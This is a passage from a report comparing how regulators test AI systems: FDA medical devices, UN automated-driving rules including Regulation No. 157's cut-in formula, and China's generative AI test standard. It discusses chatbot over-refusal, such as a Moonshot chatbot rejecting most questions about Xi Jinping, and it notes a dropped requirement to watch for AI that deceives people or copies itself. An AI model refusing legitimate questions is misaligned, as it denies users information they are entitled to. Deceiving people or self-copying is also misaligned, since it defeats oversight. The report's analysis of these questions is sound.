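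The true effect could also be larger than 1.39. The statistical model is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, which guards against false findings with only 43 recalls to analyse. It also adjusts for problems that users reported after launch. If poor testing leads to those problems, and they lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the harm of poor testing.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because someone has to notice a fault first, so a device that few hospitals use may never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them.

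The studies show that missing evidence is associated with recalls, but not that more clinical studies would have prevented them. Chen and colleagues found that companies blamed software design for 68 of 162 recalls of AI devices (42%). A realistic trial would probably have revealed some of these design faults. Companies blamed software changes for only seven recalls, although they were still investigating another 37. That is mildly reassuring about updates, but few of these devices would have had a change control plan.

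Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. This seems reasonable even without proof of cause, because doctors need to know how well a device works whether or not its maker recalls it.

### Accuracy and patients' health

Accurate software doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. IDx-DR can correctly detect eye disease in a patient who then never sees a specialist, and other software can find small growths that would never have caused harm.

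Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence that each of the 1,357 devices improved health. They ran an automated search of the medical literature for outcome studies and followed links from the FDA's summaries to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. They found registered trials for 34 devices, of which 12 had posted results. Only three devices, or 0.2%, had a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the other trials measured accuracy, as the IDx-DR trial did.

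The search probably missed some studies. A hospital may have tested a device in a trial that the FDA's summary doesn't link to, or published the results without using the product's name. But even if the search missed nine out of ten outcome trials, the true share would still be only about 2%. The researchers also point out that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the FDA's oversight failed, since the agency sees data that the public doesn't.

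Not every device needs an outcome trial. Software that measures the heart as accurately as a specialist, but faster, can be useful even if it doesn't affect survival. The case for outcome trials is much stronger for software that changes who gets treated. Under the FDA's special controls, makers mostly have to show that a device does what they say it does, which is easier to measure than whether patients benefit.

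### Proposals for generative AI

Testers can count IDx-DR's mistakes because it gives a few fixed answers about one disease, whereas a medical chatbot can receive almost any question and give almost any reply. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. These devices may pose "unique risks" compared with earlier software, according to FDA (2026).

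The paper contains 26 questions, and the FDA took comments until 19 October, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA paper isn't guidance and doesn't change any policy. It proposes to judge the risk of each function on two axes: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The table shows the four steps of the first axis. The first and last examples come from Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), and the middle two are illustrative.

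| Level of independence | Example |
|---|---|
| Information that doesn't direct the user | A health risk score |
| Information that directs the user to act | Advice to see a doctor this week |
| Action under supervision | A prescription that a doctor has to approve |
| Fully autonomous action | A prescription that the software issues itself |

The law firm Covington (2026) explains that risk generally rises with both the AI's independence and the harm a mistake could cause. A chatbot that suggests a moisturiser and one that adjusts insulin doses could be equally independent, but a mistake with insulin can kill. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that functions for patients may also need stricter controls than the same functions for doctors, because patients are less likely to recognise an error.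 The OCC's framework for bank examiners ranks AI in much the same way.

The FDA suggests testing devices through a "competency-based assessment". MedTech Dive reports that the idea comes from how doctors are evaluated, through exams, supervision and public reporting. A company would first test its device on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm the results with clinical evidence, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

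An exam makes sense when nobody can test every possible input, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations. It would have about a 74% chance of finishing a 300-question exam without giving one (0.999³⁰⁰). At 100,000 conversations a day, it would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. A doctor with the same error rate would take months to see 1,000 patients, so colleagues would have time to notice a mistake before many more followed.

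Crowell reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The capsule software is a small precedent, since its maker has to answer some of the FDA's questions after launch. The approach could work for chatbots if companies must sample real conversations and have doctors review them. Relying on complaints would be much riskier, because many patients who receive bad advice won't know it.

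According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the paper also includes questions about AI agents and "master files" for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build medical products. The FDA already uses master files for other products, letting a supplier give the agency confidential information that its customers can refer to in their applications. A model developer could therefore explain its system once to the FDA, instead of to every company that builds a device on it. But each device maker would still need to know when the underlying model changed.

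Early reactions from lawyers were mixed. Kayla Cristales of the law firm Haynes Boone told MedTech Dive that the paper was a step in the right direction and acknowledged that generative AI is "a totally different beast". Other legal experts questioned the FDA's authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products, and software that diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs resembles both a doctor and a product. The discussion paper doesn't address whether the FDA's existing powers cover its proposals.

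Some products may not reach the FDA. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to glucose sensors that people can buy without a prescription. Dexcom said it didn't need to submit the feature, which gives personalised wellness advice, for review. A competence test wouldn't help users of such a product unless the FDA also decided where wellness advice ends and medical advice begins. AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in its 2027 financial year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

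## United Nations rules for automated driving

The FDA judges most AI devices one at a time and publishes no minimum score. Vehicle regulators have set a measurable standard in one narrow area, cars that drive themselves on motorways. UN Regulation No. 157 turns "as safe as a careful human driver" into formulas that engineers can check cars against on a test track. But the rules the same regulators adopted in June 2026 for driverless cars in cities rely mainly on safety cases, audits and reports from the road.

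Both sets of rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where several dozen governments agree on common vehicle rules.

### What Regulation No. 157 allows

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to an "automated lane keeping system", which steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without the driver's help. The driver switches it on and can take over at any time. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take back control, the system must bring the car to a safe stop.

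The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, enough to drive in a motorway traffic jam. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during an emergency stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

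Some requirements are broad. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must not create more risk than a competently and carefully driven car would. With only these requirements, carmakers and inspectors would argue about which collisions were preventable, so the regulation also sets numerical limits for the most common dangers. For example, at 60 km/h the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. It must also be able to stop if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can.

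### The cut-in formula

A cut-in happens when a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. If it leaves plenty of room, any competent driver can slow down in time. If it leaves one metre, nobody can. The regulation draws the line between the two using time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The automated car must avoid a crash when:

TTC > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

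Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, in metres per second. Testers take the TTC when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The duty applies if the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

The first term comes from braking physics. A car that slows at 6 m/s² needs v² ÷ 12 metres to lose a speed difference of v, and at a closing speed of v it would cover that distance in v ÷ 12 seconds. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force.

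Suppose an automated car is travelling at 90 km/h and a lorry pulls in front of it at 54 km/h. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds, which equals a gap of 11.8 metres. The car therefore has to avoid a collision if the lorry leaves 15 metres, but a collision would not breach this part of the regulation if the lorry leaves only 10.

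| Difference in speed | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 seconds | 3.8 metres |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 seconds | 11.8 metres |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 seconds | 40.3 metres |

Two laboratories with accurate sensors should reach the same verdict on the same cut-in, which is more than most of the rules in the earlier cases can offer. The forum has amended the regulation several times since 2023, on subjects such as lane changes by heavy vehicles, but none of the changes up to 2025 listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) concerns the cut-in formula. (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks vehicle regulations.)

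A carmaker can't treat the formula as permission to crash whenever the gap is shorter. The broad duties still apply, and the system may not switch off or unreasonably change how it responds because a situation has become hopeless. Combining the precise rule with a general duty to drive safely deals with the problem of the speed limit in fog.

### Two models of a careful driver

An annex to the regulation gives guidance on which crashes count as preventable. It covers cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle in front, and "cut-outs", where the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals a stationary one. For each, engineers simulate a competent and careful human driver. The automated car should avoid any crash that the simulated driver avoids.

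The annex offers two such drivers. The first reacts in fixed steps:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in when the other car's centre has moved | 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane |
| Decides that there is a risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 seconds later |
| Reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 seconds after that |

With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, this driver closes the gap by 11.5 metres before the brakes come on and by about 9.5 more while slowing down. The total of 21 metres is larger than the 11.8 metres in the cut-in formula because it is measured from an earlier moment, when the other car first drifts out of its usual path.

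The second driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The model calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how critical the gap is, and for any score above zero the braking is:

braking = 4 + 2 × score (in m/s²)

Comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and maximum braking is 6 m/s², so a score of 0.5 produces braking of 5 m/s². A separate score triggers gentler braking at longer distances. Anyone can download the model's software and rerun the classification.

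Some of the values describe normal driving. Cars typically wander up to 0.375 metres from the middle of the lane, so a driver who braked at every smaller movement would brake constantly. The reaction times and braking force describe an attentive person in a car with driver-assistance features, on a road with good grip. The regulation does not include the experiments behind these figures. Negotiation also influenced the values. Germany presented a paper on the reasons for the cut-in requirement, and the terms of the formula were still unsettled when the working party met in 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

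These choices determine which crashes the car must avoid. If the first driver were distracted and took half a second longer to react, the driver would need 26 metres instead of 21, and the regulation would excuse more crashes. If the cut-in formula assumed braking at 7.6 m/s² instead of 6, its threshold would fall from 1.2 to about 1.0 seconds, and the car would have to avoid more crashes. Modelling an attentive driver sets the standard above average human performance. Under the annex, automated systems should also prevent some crashes that the modelled driver could not, so the human benchmark is a minimum.

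### Why regulators did not write formulas for city streets

The formulas work because motorways exclude most of what makes driving difficult. A driverless taxi in a city has to deal with children, cyclists, junctions, roadworks and police officers waving it through a red light. If a regulator described each situation by ten features with five possible values each, there would be nearly ten million combinations. Someone would have to decide what a careful driver should do in each one, with distances specified in metres.

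GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records difficulty in defining the "other road users" that an automated car has to consider. In May 2026 an expert proposed including animals, but the working party put off the decision after some members asked whether the car would then have to respond to insects. In the same records, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explains that the new rules depend more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

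### The global rules of 2026

The forum adopted two matching texts on 24 June 2026 because its members belong to two different treaties. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, while European authorities approve each vehicle type before anyone can sell it.

| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China | 1958 agreement, which includes the EU, Japan and the UK |
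| Legal effect | Each country decides how far to put it into national law | Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals |
| Status in early December 2026 | Adopted, but not binding on companies until a country acts | Not yet in force |

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after publication, which was too optimistic for this regulation.

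The United States supported the global text but may never adopt it. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that a country can decline to adopt a regulation if it notifies the forum and gives its reasons. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, predicts that the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its own regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the UN draft sets no numerical performance thresholds. China, by contrast, is writing a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions to the global draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

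Under the global rules, a manufacturer must define the conditions in which its system can drive, including the roads, speeds, weather and light. It must run an audited safety management system that covers the cars from design through their use on the road. It must test the cars in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, and show that its simulator is credible. Each car must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor its fleet and report dangerous events to the authorities.

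The UN automated driving regulation requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Regulation No. 157 uses much the same phrase, but under the automated driving regulation the manufacturer works out what it means. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs would have companies explain how they apply the idea, using a model of a driver, data on real drivers or a combination, and it treats no approach as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same regulation using quite different benchmarks for a competent and careful driver.

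The forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, so more precise requirements may follow. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework.

### How an authority judges a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it and the evidence behind the argument. The manufacturer must convince the authority that its system is free from "unreasonable risk" in the conditions where it will drive. The table shows a small, illustrative piece of a robotaxi's safety case, with questions a good assessor might ask.

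| Part of the case | What the company submits | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The robotaxi is no likelier than a careful driver to hit a cyclist when it turns across a cycle lane. | Which careful driver, and from what data? |
| Argument | It sees cyclists early enough to stop at every junction in its area. | What if a parked van hides the lane? |
| Track tests | It made 300 turns in front of a dummy cyclist without touching it. | Did the company choose the speeds and the weather? |
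| Simulation | It made one million simulated turns with no serious collision. | Do the simulated cyclists swerve and wobble as real ones do? |
| Monitoring | The company will count near misses every month. | Who decides what counts as a near miss, and how many would stop the service? |

Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if they find the evidence unconvincing. Regulation No. 157 already works partly this way. The approval authority must use spot checks and tests to verify that the company's reasoning is strong enough and that the company follows the processes it describes.

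A safety case suits a technology with too many situations to list, because the company must state its reasoning where others can challenge it. But its quality is hard to measure. No score separates a good safety case from a bad one, and an authority with ten experienced engineers will find flaws that an authority with two will miss. A manufacturer can choose the country where it applies, and other countries then generally accept the approval. When Switzerland asked which authorities need the competencies set out in the new regulation, the UK replied that only those granting approvals do. Relying on other countries' approvals helps the system scale, since a small country doesn't need its own experts, but the most lenient authority could set the level for everyone.

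Guidance could narrow the differences. The draft covers simulators, safety cases and reportable events, but GlobalAutoRegs says it introduces no new obligations. One dispute is over whether a collision counts as failing to meet the regulation. An early version listed a collision as an example of failure, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* contains a proposal to delete that example because some collisions are unavoidable or someone else's fault. That is true, but if a crash isn't automatically a failure, the company's own account of it becomes very important.

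### How many miles without a death are enough

Human drivers kill people very rarely per mile, so the simpler approach of letting automated cars drive and counting the deaths would take a very large number of miles.

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. The standard error used for ordinary pass rates is no help, because with no failures it comes out as zero. Instead, let r be the true death rate per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

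(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ʳⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so:

upper bound on r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to the 300 track turns in the safety case, which show only that the rate of collisions with cyclists is probably below 3 ÷ 300, or one in 100 turns, and no city would accept a taxi with a rate that high.

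The federal government estimates that the US traffic death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024, and preliminary figures for 2025 were somewhat lower. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet's rate is below 1.2, a company needs 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death. If there is one death, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7 and the required distance to roughly 395 million miles.

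Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, and arrived at 275 million miles. That looked impractical then, since 100 test cars would have needed about 12 years of driving day and night. It is more feasible for a commercial fleet: 2,500 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 250 million miles in two years. But they would already have been carrying passengers during those two years, so the result would come too late to decide whether to let them start.

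The UN benchmark is a careful driver, whereas the US average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, the distance needed doubles to 500 million miles. Companies also change their software often. With an update every two months, that fleet of 2,500 would drive only about 21 million miles on each version, and a clean record over that distance is compatible with a rate of 14 deaths per 100 million miles. Miles on an old version count towards the new one only if the company can show that the update made nothing worse. The FDA's change control plans deal with the same problem in medicine.

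### The airliner target

Aviation has a far stricter target. Under US and European guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic system failure should be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion flight hours. To derive this number, regulators started with past experience, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one in ten million hours for all such faults together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

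By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than 800 years.

Engineers therefore rely on redundancy. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both computers, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the target allows. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

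This reasoning works well for valves and wires, whose failure rates manufacturers can measure, but badly for software, because two copies of the same program make the same mistake at the same moment. Aviation regulators set requirements for how developers write, review and test software rather than asking for its failure rate. These requirements get stricter as the consequences of a fault get worse. Automated cars face the same limit, because two copies of a neural network that can't recognise a person in a wheelchair would both miss the same person.

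### Simulation and less serious crashes

Simulation works best for situations that engineers know about but rarely encounter. If a dangerous cut-in happens once every 100,000 miles, a company that simulates a million of them covers as many as it would encounter in 100 billion miles of driving. It can also vary the speeds and gaps, replay real crashes and rerun everything after each update.

But those 100 billion miles are evidence only about cut-ins. If nobody has modelled a pedestrian who is thrown under the car by another vehicle, a clean record in the simulator doesn't show how the car would handle that case. Running more simulations also doesn't correct the simulator's errors, such as cyclists who always brake at junctions when one real cyclist in 50 doesn't. The UN's requirement that companies prove their simulators credible is therefore probably one of its most useful.

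Researchers can also work around the small number of deaths by studying less serious crashes, which are much more common. In a peer-reviewed comparison published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The robotaxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse.

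These differences are too large to explain easily by faults in the comparison alone. The researchers work for Waymo, but companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the underlying data. The figures for human drivers are less certain because people don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Even if the robotaxis caused no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on their death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate. Using injuries to predict deaths requires assuming that the two fall together. A robotaxi that had 80% fewer injury crashes than a human driver, each five times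 as likely to kill, would cause just as many deaths. Waymo's results show no sign of this, since serious injuries fell about as much as minor ones, but a rare software fault could produce it.

### Type approval and its alternatives

Under Regulation No. 157, a carmaker submits a vehicle and its documents to a national authority, which tests the vehicle and audits the company's safety work. The company can't sell the system in that country without approval, and it must notify the authority of every modification to the approved type. The authority normally inspects the company's production checks every two years and can withdraw the approval if production cars don't match the one it tested. In the European Union, approval authorities or the technical services that work for them also assess fully automated vehicles.

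Type approval is strong enforcement before sale, but Volkswagen's diesel cars were approved despite software that cheated emissions tests. The new UN rules add monitoring after sale. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will supplement them with a national system of authorisation, operator licences and supervision, as Gardner explains.

The United States has no federal approval process for automated cars, so enforcement happens mostly after something goes wrong. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. In a 2026 notice, it asked to renew the requirement for three years in a streamlined form, focused on the information most critical to safety. The reports don't have to include miles driven, so readers can calculate a crash rate only if the company publishes its mileage. NHTSA can also investigate defects and order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars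 may use their roads. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles and, for carrying passengers, another from the California Public Utilities Commission.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) and injuring her badly.

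The next day, Cruise staff met with the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department said the staff showed the video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. The staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

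California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the withheld information. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and a $500,000 criminal fine, after admitting it had filed a false report. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business, so fines of about $2.1 million would hardly have changed its behaviour. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off Californian roads, and the company soon paused its operations across the country. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

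The incident shows how much a safety case depends on honest reporting. A regulator that has to watch a company's video over a video call can't be sure it has seen everything. The data recorders in the UN rules should help, because the draft guidance would let investigators retrieve the data through a standard interface, but investigators would still need to know there was something to look for. The crash also involved a sequence that few people would have listed as a test scenario, in which the robotaxi was not at fault for the first impact but was at fault for the second injury.

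### A recall for passing school buses

In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis because their software could let them drive past a school bus that had stopped to let children on or off. In this kind of recall, the company sends new software to the cars, so they do not have to go to a garage. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 such violations since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

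The traffic law here clearly requires drivers to stop when the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The district's buses carry cameras that record anyone who passes, so the district could count the violations without asking Waymo for data, and could tell that the first repair hadn't worked.

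## China's numerical test standard for generative AI services

China has set numerical pass marks for chatbots, which can face an even wider range of situations than robotaxis. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public are expected to test samples of the training data and of the chatbot's answers and refusals, and the national standard gives a sample size and a pass mark for each.

### The standard and the filing procedure

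The current version is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), published by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the 2025 version.

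The "T" in the code marks a recommended standard, which is voluntary by itself. Its force comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 of the measures calls for a security assessment, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the 2024 document set the criteria for this assessment. The 2025 standard also supports filing, a procedure that services offered to the public must complete if they could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

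Under the 2024 document, a company assesses its own service or hires an outside assessor, then submits the report with its filing. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. The company files through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It must also file its algorithm separately, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers. An application that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter procedure, registration, with the local office.

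A failed test doesn't automatically block a filing. The 2024 document lets a company report that it "partially" meets the requirements, or that it achieves the same safety in another way. Neither version specifies what the regulator must do with a service that doesn't meet them.

The newer version is looser in some places. Under the 2024 document, companies were supposed to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company choose the number. It also drops an instruction to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons.

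### What companies have to test

A company first samples each source of training data, such as a website. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. After collection, it checks the data again, filters it and then runs the tests below.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
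| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

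The 90% mark is in the main text of the 2025 standard. The sample sizes and the other pass marks in the table are in an appendix of methods "for reference", so they are even further from being compulsory.

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. The company writes the questions itself, but the bank has to include a minimum number for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
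|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

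These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company chooses how to distribute the other 870 or more. It must update the bank at least once a month.

The score is easy to recalculate, but different reviewers may judge the same answers differently. Each company writes its own criteria for recognising the 31 risks, and some of those risks, such as harming "the national image" or violating business ethics, are open to interpretation. If a second team of reviewers rejected another 30 of 1,000 answers, a score of 91% would drop to 88%, and the service would fail. The software check can also miss harmful answers, because a keyword filter can pass one that contains none of the listed words.

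### Why refusals need two pass marks

A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on the questions it should refuse. It would also do very well on the 90% test, because a refusal rarely contains any of the listed risks. It would fail only because the standard also limits refusals of legitimate questions. A chatbot that answered every question would meet that limit but fail the test on questions it should refuse.

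| Illustrative service | Prohibited questions refused | Legitimate questions refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 | Fail |
| Answers everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | Fail |
| Tells most of them apart | 288 of 300 (96%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | Pass |

The two scores work like sensitivity and specificity in a medical test. A company can raise either score by making its chatbot more or less cautious, but to raise both it has to make the chatbot better at distinguishing questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

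The legitimate questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health. This stops a company from avoiding trouble by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. But each subject needs only 20 questions, which is 4% of a bank of 500, so a chatbot could refuse all 20 questions about health, answer everything else and still be under the 5% limit.

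Companies seem to avoid some subjects. 80 Level's *China to Restrict AI Chatbots If They Aren't Socialist Enough*, which relays 2024 press reports, describes a chatbot from Moonshot that rejected most questions about President Xi Jinping despite the limit on refusals.

### A service that scores 91%

Suppose reviewers accept 910 of a service's 1,000 answers. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 93%. The service passes because the 90% threshold applies to the measured rate, but its true rate could be lower. A service with a true rate of 89% would have about a 17% chance of passing this test. If the standard required the whole interval to be above 90%, the service would need about 919 acceptable answers.

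The interval also applies only to questions like those in the bank. Most people ask a chatbot about recipes or homework rather than separatism, so a 9% failure rate on the test doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary answers are unacceptable.

The content of the 90 failures matters more than the margin of error. The test counts an insulting remark about people from one province and advice that could kill someone as one failure each. The bank of 2,000 questions must include only 20 on harm to health, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A service could give a dangerous answer to all ten and still be allowed 90 more failures.

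The training data tests leave a similar gap. If a company trains on a billion documents and 96% are acceptable, 40 million are unacceptable. Testing 4,000 documents measures that percentage to within about 0.6 points, but gives little indication of how much damage the unacceptable ones could do.

### How many services the system handles

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). An average of about 50 services a month therefore completed filing in the first ten months of 2026.

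The tests are manageable for most companies. For a text-only service, reviewers have to check at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At one minute each, that takes about 93 hours, or a little over two working weeks for one person. Registration also spreads the work, since hundreds of applications can rely on a model that its developer has already filed.

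Companies do most of this testing, but the regulator also tests models itself. A Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* describes a mandatory review in which officials ask each model batches of questions, many about politics and Xi Jinping. The review covered ByteDance and Alibaba, among other companies.

The regulator may also ask for more than the official minimums. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the process, reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes the report. Those figures are at least ten times the minimums in the 2024 document. If they are right, a company that prepared only for the published test could have far too few questions.

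### What happens when the model changes

After an "important" update, the company has to assess the service again and keep a record. The standard doesn't define "important" or require the company to send the new results to anyone. By contrast, a medical device maker with an FDA change control plan agrees with the regulator beforehand on its tests and acceptance criteria.

The CAC's notice lists only one filed service whose details changed in September and October 2026. Developers surely updated more than one of some 1,200 services in two months, so most updates probably don't lead to a new entry. But some changes in how people can use a service do need a new entry. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple completed filing for Apple Intelligence on tablets and laptops.

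CSET's translation of the standard includes a note questioning how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China. Reassessment after updates seems especially hard to enforce, because a company in a hurry decides for itself whether its update was important enough to require it.

### How the chatbots behave

The regulator's notices don't include test scores, so outsiders can't check whether a filed service still meets the pass marks. Existing independent tests used different questions, so they provide only indirect evidence.

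The controls on political content appear to work well. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, which received the same questions in Chinese through accounts located in New York. All three closely followed the government's position on its political system, ideology and territorial claims.

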